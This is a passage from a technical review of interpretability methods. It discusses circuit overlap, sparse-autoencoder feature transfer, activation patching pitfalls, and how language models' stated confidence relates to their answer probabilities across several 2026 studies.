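Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", which call for "are" and "is". They scored each edge between components by multiplying the difference in the sending component's activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the output score at the receiving component. They averaged the gradient over several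 steps between the prompts and kept the 2.5% of edges with the largest scores as the circuit.

The simplest comparison counts the edges in both circuits and divides by the edges in either:

IoU = |E_A ∩ E_B| / |E_A ∪ E_B|

Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 20 edges have an intersection over union (IoU) of 20/180 = 0.11. Two random circuits that each contain 2.5% of the network's edges would have an IoU of about 0.013.

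IoU gives every edge the same weight, so Kisako and colleagues also tested whether one task's circuit could support the other. They ran task A normally on the edges in B's circuit and replaced the signal on every other edge with the signal from the altered prompt. If m is the output score, the faithfulness of B's circuit for task A is the average of

(m_mixed − m_altered) / (m_normal − m_altered)

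It is 1 if B's circuit fully preserves the model's behaviour on A, and 0 if keeping it is no better than using the altered prompt. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Circuit taken from | Tested on calculation | Tested on calculation in words | Tested on subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.01 |
| Calculation in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.13 |

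Kisako and colleagues found that the circuit for arithmetic in digits supports arithmetic in words almost as well as the circuit for arithmetic in words does, even though the tokens differ. It doesn't support subject–verb agreement at all. They conclude that language and arithmetic use largely separate circuits. Faithfulness could be high even when the overlap between circuits, measured by intersection over union (IoU), was low, probably because a few important edges serve several tasks. They caution that low overlap does not prove independence.

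The separation is less complete in the other direction. The subject–verb circuit scores 0.24 on calculation, 40% of the score of calculation's own circuit, and the circuits for the other two purely linguistic tasks reach 38% and 48%. On a task where the model had to identify which part of an expression to calculate first, the gendered-pronoun circuit scored 0.35 and the calculation circuit 0.36, so circuits with no obvious connection to the task seem able to achieve much of this score. The results tables don't include random circuits of equal size, which would show what score to expect without specific sharing.

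Circuit size also affects how well a circuit transfers between tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out an expression in words, without calculating it, reached 71% of the calculation circuit's score on calculation. Kisako and colleagues suspect that this circuit, fixed at 2.5% of edges, includes edges that spelling doesn't need. In Qwen3-8B, they also used the smallest circuits that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on their own tasks, and the spelling circuits then transferred less well.

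Two circuits can share an edge without sharing a direction, because one attention head can send different signals along the same edge. Even if the circuits for A and B share most of their edges, the researcher still has to patch components of the signals on those edges to find out whether A and B use the same components.

### Are shared features interchangeable?

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) tested whether high CKA predicts that a model can use one representation in place of another. Five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solved the same school maths problems in six languages. The paper used CKA between languages to choose a range of layers in each model, 78 in total.

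At each chosen layer, the researchers trained two sparse autoencoders, each representing an activation with 128 active features. The first was trained only to reconstruct activations, and the second was also trained to give similar features to activations from the same problem in different languages. The researchers then ran the model on the same problem in two languages and found the features active in both runs. They replaced the values of those features in one run with the values from the other and left the rest of the activation unchanged. They measured how far this patch shifted the next-token probabilities, subtracted the shift caused by a patch within one language, and divided by the number of features replaced.

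The second autoencoder raised CKA at nearly every layer, but it did not reliably make features more interchangeable:

| Model | Average rise in CKA | Layers with less disruption per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |

The Gemma results show most clearly that the same features can be active in both languages without their values being interchangeable. With the ordinary autoencoder, 87–96% of active features were the same in both languages, but exchanging their values changed the most likely next token in 18–63% of cases, depending on the layer.

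Dividing by the number of features exaggerates some of the gains. In layers 23 to 27 of Llama, the second autoencoder found 2.4 to 4.2 times as many shared features as the first. Total disruption (disruption per feature times the number of features) is almost the same for both autoencoders at layers 26 and 27, and higher for the second at layers 23 to 25. The Qwen result is more robust because total disruption also fell in 19 of 25 layers.

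Bogdanov and Huang included two controls at seven representative layers. One took the replacement values from a different problem, and the other shuffled the values among the shared features. The proper patch caused less disruption per feature than the control in 25 of 28 comparisons. This suggests that the shared features carry some information about the particular problem, but it does not show that they carry the reasoning. Many of the most consistently shared features responded to punctuation or to phrases that introduce the answer.

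The choice of layers may also be less reliable than it looks. Llama solved only 60 problems in all six languages. With so few inputs, ordinary CKA between two unrelated sites with an effective dimension of 100 would be about 0.63. A layer could therefore rank highly because its activations vary in more dimensions.

### Activations the model would never produce

An intervention can disrupt a model simply by giving later layers an input unlike any they received in training. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) shows that this disruption can be severe even when two representations appear well aligned. Zhang and Xin fitted a linear map from the activations of Pythia-160M to those of the larger Pythia-410M, and inserted the mapped activations into the larger model as it answered questions requiring several steps of reasoning.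 The experiment used two models, so it is only indirect evidence about two sites in one model.

After scaling to equal length, the mapped activations had a cosine of about 0.97 with the larger model's own. The share of outputs containing the right answer was:

| Intervention on the larger model | Right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Its own activation, reinserted | 8.8% |
| Small amount of mapped activation added | 9.3% |
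| Replaced by mapped activation | 0.3% |
| Replaced by mapped activation, length corrected | 0.8% |
| Replaced by a random vector of normal length | 0.0% |

The 0.4-point gain from the small addition is within the margin of error. The mapped vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. Reinserting the model's own activation had no effect, so the procedure did not cause the loss. Mapped activations from the wrong question gave about the same low accuracy as those from the right one, so they carried little usable information about the particular question. Cosine similarity can still be high if it comes mostly from a component common to all questions.

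The failure to improve on 8.8% is weaker evidence than the damage from replacement, because the larger model already had the full question and its context, and the smaller one may have had nothing useful to add. Giving the larger model text written by the smaller one in place of the context didn't help either (8.3%).

To reduce this problem within one model, a researcher can keep the mean when removing a subspace, or replace the component with one from another real input. Comparing the length of the edited activation with that of normal activations also helps. Components from real inputs can still form an unnatural combination. If s and a nearly always have the same sign, patching s from one input into another can produce a pair of values that almost never occurs in the model, and both A and B may then change for reasons unrelated to their normal computation.

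### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also hide a real dependence. Suppose a model normally takes s from the answer token when it computes its stated confidence, but an earlier token holds a second copy. If a researcher removes s from the answer token, a later attention head may attend more to the other copy, so that the stated confidence hardly changes. Normalisation can have a similar effect. Most transformers rescale the activation before each layer, so removing a large component makes the rest larger in the next layer's input.

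A null result from cross-ablation is therefore weak evidence that A and B are separate. The evidence is stronger if removing B's own subspace at the same site causes a large loss, because later layers evidently could not compensate for that removal. If neither removal has much effect, the researcher can remove the subspace at every later layer and relevant token, which also deletes other copies stored in the same directions. The researcher can also hold the outputs of later attention heads at their normal values while removing the subspace, so that the heads cannot respond to the change. An effect that appears only under these procedures is evidence that the model normally uses the subspace but can compensate for its removal. Both procedures disturb the model more than a single edit does, so each needs its own random-subspace controls.

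## A case worked through: stated confidence and answer probabilities

Four studies from 2026 help show whether a model's stated confidence and the confidence implied by its answer probabilities come from the same computation. However, the studies use different measures and do not all compare the same two quantities.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) decoded both confidences from a single activation in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces where a model computes the confidence it states. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) mainly compares how well each confidence predicts correctness with how well it predicts the model's later decision to stand by its answer. All three studies come from Google DeepMind and share a lead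 author, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups. A fourth study, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania, compares stated confidence with accuracy.

### The quantities and where the studies recorded them

Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports when asked. In most of the DeepMind experiments, the model picked one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale from 0 to 1. Miao and Ungar asked for a number from 0 to 100.

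Probability-based confidence is easiest to define for multiple-choice questions, where it is the probability of the option the model picks. Raw probabilities are often too high, so Kumaran, Daw and colleagues divided the model's scores for the options by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. They chose the temperature on 1,000 separate questions to make confidence match accuracy as closely as possible. For Gemma 3 27B, the temperature was 5.1. If the four options have scores of 5.1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has a raw probability of 0.98 and a calibrated probability of 0.48.

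When questions have more than two answer options, changing the temperature can reverse which of two questions has the higher confidence. In Gemma 3 27B, stated confidence had a correlation of 0.37 with the calibrated probability but only 0.15 with the raw one. The apparent overlap between stated confidence and answer probabilities therefore depends on how the researcher converts those probabilities into a confidence.

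A free-form answer has several tokens, each with its own probability. For these answers, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues used six summaries of the tokens' log-probabilities, including the mean and the minimum.

Correctness is a third quantity, measured either as whether one answer is right or, by Miao and Ungar, as the share of 50 sampled answers that are right. Neither stated confidence nor answer probability is a good substitute for it. On the multiple-choice questions, Gemma's calibrated probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.63, and its stated confidence did so with an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance.

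The studies also recorded activations at different tokens:

- Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used the colon at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers.
- Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues used that colon and several later tokens, including the newline after the answer and the final colon, where the model is about to state its confidence.
- Kumaran used a position immediately after the answer.
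- Miao and Ungar used the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

### Decoding both confidences before the answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B hard factual questions with four options each. In a separate run, they showed the model the question, the options and its own answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They trained two ridge probes on activations from the first run for 1,999 questions, testing on held-out fifths of the data. They examined both probes at layer 37, where stated confidence was easiest to decode.

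To check that a probe for one kind of confidence was not just picking up the other, they predicted the first from the second alone, then measured how much R² rose when they added the activations as predictors.

| | Stated confidence | Probability-based confidence |
|---|---|---|
| R² from activations alone | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Gain from adding activations to the other confidence | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Gain from adding the other confidence to activations | 0.002 | 0.002 |

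These figures are consistent. For stated confidence, the activations and the calibrated probability together give an R² of 0.392. Subtracting the 0.27 gained by adding the activations leaves 0.12 for the calibrated probability alone, which is close to 0.14, the square of the reported correlation.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues conclude that the activation holds one richer representation of confidence, and that the two measurable confidences are partial readouts of it through partly independent channels. There is good evidence that the activation holds more than the two confidences. After they controlled for both, it still predicted whether the model would abstain when a later prompt allowed it to, with an AUROC of 0.77. The AUROC was 0.75 when they also controlled for the probabilities of all four options.

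The evidence for a single representation is weaker because it comes from refitted decoding at one site. The gains would look the same if the site stored the two confidences on separate axes, so they can't distinguish one representation with two readouts from two representations.

The near-zero gains in the last row may also be underestimates. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues used one penalty for all the weights in a similar regression. If this regression also used a single penalty, one extra column alongside thousands of activation coordinates would get little weight, even if it was informative.

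A more basic problem is that the stated confidence came from a different run. The activation at the colon in the first run can't have produced it directly, because only the chosen answer passed from that run to the next. Later layers do compute the answer probabilities directly from that activation. A successful probe for stated confidence shows that the first run contained information that predicts the rating in the second. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues say that their diagram of the two readouts is not a claim about how information flows within a single run.

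There is some evidence that the two kinds of confidence diverge across layers. The R² for probability-based confidence kept rising, reaching 0.74 at the final layer, while the R² for stated confidence peaked around layers 37 to 40 and then fell. However, the final activation fully determines the option probabilities, so a linear probe with an R² of 0.74 misses some of the information present. The R² of 0.39 for stated confidence may likewise understate what the activation contains.

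### Separate subspaces for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and reported detailed geometric results for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction tuning. In one prompt, they asked the model to solve a problem without mentioning confidence. In another, they asked how confident it was that it could solve the problem, without solving it. Ridge probes reached a test R² of up to 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' readout vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

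They reduced the activations to 200 dimensions and then extracted ten directions for each quantity, because comparing two single vectors can miss a shared subspace. The mean principal angle between the two subspaces ranged from 76.0° to 79.6° across layers, compared with 79.1° for random subspaces.

If the two subspaces fully shared a direction, one angle between them would be near zero, even if the other nine were large. The smallest angle at any layer was 56.8°, or a cosine of 0.55. For random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 200-dimensional space, the largest cosine should be about 0.45, so the two subspaces may overlap slightly at that layer. At later layers, the smallest angle exceeded 62°, which is close to what chance would produce.

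Miao and Ungar then tested erasure in both directions by removing each subspace and fitting new probes to the remaining activations:

| Subspace removed | R² kept for stated confidence | R² kept for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96–99% | about 0% |
| Stated confidence | about 0% | 72–96% |

If the information were spread evenly, removing ten random dimensions out of 200 would remove about 5% of it. Stated confidence loses no more than that, but accuracy loses considerably more at some layers, which is hard to reconcile with complete separation.

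They also predicted each quantity using only the other's subspace (refitted decoding in both directions), and the R² never exceeded 0.056. In this analysis, the directions specific to accuracy explained only 17–28% of the variance in accuracy, compared with 59–78% for stated confidence. A weak accuracy probe limits what any comparison can show. The shared part would also be small if stated confidence and accuracy barely correlated in the data, whatever the model computes.

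The encoding directions looked less separate than the readouts. Miao and Ungar estimated each encoding direction as the mean difference between high and low cases. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21. When it asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell to −0.63 at layer 15.

They attribute the reversal to reasoning that interferes with the confidence signal, but they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The request for a solution could still affect those activations. If stated confidence and accuracy were negatively correlated under that prompt, that could also produce opposing mean differences, even if the model stored them on separate axes.

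### Do the two results conflict?

The findings of Miao and Ungar are compatible with those of Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, mainly because "calibration" refers to different quantities. In one study it is accuracy over repeated attempts, and in the other it is a rescaled answer probability. These two quantities can differ widely. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B's answer probability differed from its accuracy by an average of 75 percentage points, while its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 36. Finding separate subspaces for accuracy and stated confidence is therefore little evidence of where the model represents answer probability.

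The models and prompts also differ. Gemma 3 27B rated a particular answer after seeing four options, whereas Qwen2.5-7B rated its chance of solving a problem it had not attempted. Gemma's rating might draw on a comparison between the options, which Qwen could not make. In Gemma, activations at the end of the question, before the options, predicted neither its stated confidence nor the confidence implied by its answer probabilities.

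Both results could hold even with the same model, site and quantities, because two perpendicular subspaces at one site would also produce large gains. "One richer representation" and "two separate subspaces" may then describe the same activations, unless the first also means that the confidences share directions. Comparing the two probes in Gemma would help settle this.

### Where a model computes the confidence it states

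Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues asked whether a model computes its stated confidence only when asked for it, or already has it after processing the answer. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, its own earlier answer and a request for a confidence rating, and intervened while the model processed this prompt.

Steering vectors built from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases changed the confidence rating when added at the newline after the answer, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Adding them at the final colon also changed the rating, most strongly at layers 30 to 35. This suggests that confidence information reaches the newline before it reaches the final colon.

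Activation patching supported this account. The researchers replaced the answer's token embeddings with averages, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the newline in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. They also swapped newline activations between questions. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered a high rating more than one from another high-confidence question did, so the effect was not just general disruption.

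The same interventions had no effect at the colon before the answer. A probe there explained only about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the newline. Stated confidence therefore does not seem to depend much on the state from which the model computes the probability of the first answer token. The probabilities of any later answer tokens are computed at later positions. Steering at the first answer token also had no effect, but steering at the last answer token did.

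Probes also predicted stated confidence at positions where intervention had no effect, including the token immediately after the newline and an earlier colon in the rating instructions. An R² of 0.39 at a position before the answer is therefore weak evidence that the model derives its stated confidence from that position.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues blocked attention between tokens in a shorter prompt to trace how information moved. Preventing the final colon from attending to the newline changed up to 21% of ratings. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control. In the longer prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the newline had no effect, but stopping every later token from attending to the newline changed 20% of ratings. The information probably took other routes through the instructions.

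The six log-probability summaries together explained little of the variation in stated confidence (R² = 0.10). Ratings of the same questions in two runs had a correlation of 0.63. If we treat this as the reliability of the ratings, correcting for noise raises R² to only about 0.16, so noise in the ratings is not the main reason for the weak relationship. The summaries could still miss relevant information, because the probability of a free-form answer also depends on how many ways there are to word it.

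Adding the newline activations to these summaries raised R² by 0.38. This gain can't be compared directly with the 0.75 above because the two analyses used different penalties. The activations do help predict stated confidence beyond what the six summaries predict, but stated confidence and the answer probabilities could still share an earlier source.

The lack of an effect before the answer is compatible with a steering result from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues. They steered Gemma 3 27B at the last prompt token, using vectors built from differences in answer probability. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest low-confidence steering to 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence steering. Abstaining was one of the answer options, so the vector acted on the token the model was about to produce. They did not measure its effect on stated confidence.

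These interventions suggest that the model computes much of its stated confidence after the answer, whereas it must compute answer probabilities earlier. The two could still have a common source, because at the newline the model may gather information from the answer tokens that also influenced those tokens' probabilities. Teplica and colleagues (2025), cited by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, found that some of the same model components contribute to correct answers and to internal estimates of uncertainty. Neither result shows whether stated confidence and answer probability depend on the same components.

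### Confidence and the decision to commit

Kumaran compared stated and probability-based confidence in a two-stage task. A model first answered a question, then rated its confidence in a separate step. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". The main comparison covered four models without extended reasoning, each on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

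For each confidence measure, Kumaran subtracted the AUROC for predicting correctness from the AUROC for predicting the model's later decision. The difference exceeded 0.05 in seven of eight cases for confidence ratings in words, but in only two of eight for calibrated probability. Stated confidence usually predicted what the model would do better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

This difference could arise without a separate commitment signal, as Kumaran recognises. Suppose a model's confidence equals its exact chance of being right on each question, these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. Its confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.83, because an answer with a 70% chance of being right is still wrong 30% of the time. The difference of 0.17 is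 within the range Kumaran observed.

A second analysis compared how much each confidence measure contributed to predicting the two outcomes. Calibrated probability alone accounted for 42–87% of the explained variation in correctness, and the stated ratings added a median of about 2%. For the later decision, the confidence measures shared a median of 45% of the explained variation. The stronger of the two stated ratings, in words or as a number, uniquely added a median of 34%, compared with 11% for calibrated probability.

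Kumaran also residualised stated confidence against calibrated probability. The remainder still predicted the decision but predicted correctness at close to chance. This is good evidence that stated confidence contains something beyond the measured probability. That extra component could be a readiness to commit, as Kumaran proposes, or a persistent error in the model's self-assessment. For example, a model that overrates its knowledge of chess might state high confidence and stand by its wrong answers.

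Part of the link could also come from the format, because the model is judging an answer it has already given both when it rates its confidence and when it makes the later decision. The format is unlikely to explain all of it, because in the experiment by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, stated confidence still improved the prediction of abstention in all four models even though the abstention prompt did not show an earlier answer.

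In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the internal state after the answer predicted the later decision before the model had seen the commitment prompt. Kumaran reports that the components for the decision and for correctness are approximately perpendicular. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed later abstention. This connects stated confidence to behaviour, but we cannot infer the angle between the directions for stated confidence and answer probability from the angle between those for correctness and the decision.

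### Tests run and tests missing

The available results cover several measures, but the most detailed geometry concerns accuracy instead of answer probability:

| Measure | Quantities compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Stated and probability-based confidence | 0.32–0.43 in four models |
| Refitted decoding at one site | Stated and probability-based confidence | R² of 0.39 and 0.58, with gains of 0.27 and 0.45 |
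| Residualisation of the scores | Stated confidence against answer probability | Remainder predicts the decision to commit, but barely predicts correctness |
| Cosine between readouts | Stated confidence and accuracy | Below 0.04 |
| Principal angles | Stated confidence and accuracy | Mean of 76.0–79.6°, against 79.1° for random subspaces |
| Refitted decoding from the other's subspace | Stated confidence and accuracy, both directions | R² of at most 0.056 |
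| Erasure followed by new probes | Stated confidence and accuracy, both directions | 96–99% of R² kept for stated confidence, 72–96% for accuracy |
| Intervention before the answer | Effect on stated confidence | None found with free-form answers |
| Frozen transfer | Stated and probability-based confidence, both directions | Missing |
| Erasure | Stated and probability-based confidence, both directions | Missing |
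| Cosine, principal angles and CKA | Stated and probability-based confidence | Missing |

"Missing" here means that Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues and Miao and Ungar did not report the test for that pair.

Frozen transfer would be the easiest test to add, because Kumaran, Daw and colleagues have already trained both probes at one site. If the only link were the 0.37 correlation between stated confidence and answer probability in the data, the probability probe should correlate with stated confidence at about 0.76 × 0.37 = 0.28, and the stated-confidence probe should correlate with answer probability at about 0.62 × 0.37 = 0.23. Scores clearly above these baselines would be evidence of shared directions.

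Testing erasure both ways requires a position before the answer, such as the colon that precedes it. There, a researcher could remove the directions for answer probability and measure the confidence stated later in the same run. In the reverse test, they would remove the directions for stated confidence and measure the answer probabilities. Only the first test is possible at the newline after the answer, because changing the representation there can't affect the probabilities of earlier tokens.

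The first test would have to keep the answer text fixed. Otherwise, the intervention could change the model's answer, and that alone might change its stated confidence.
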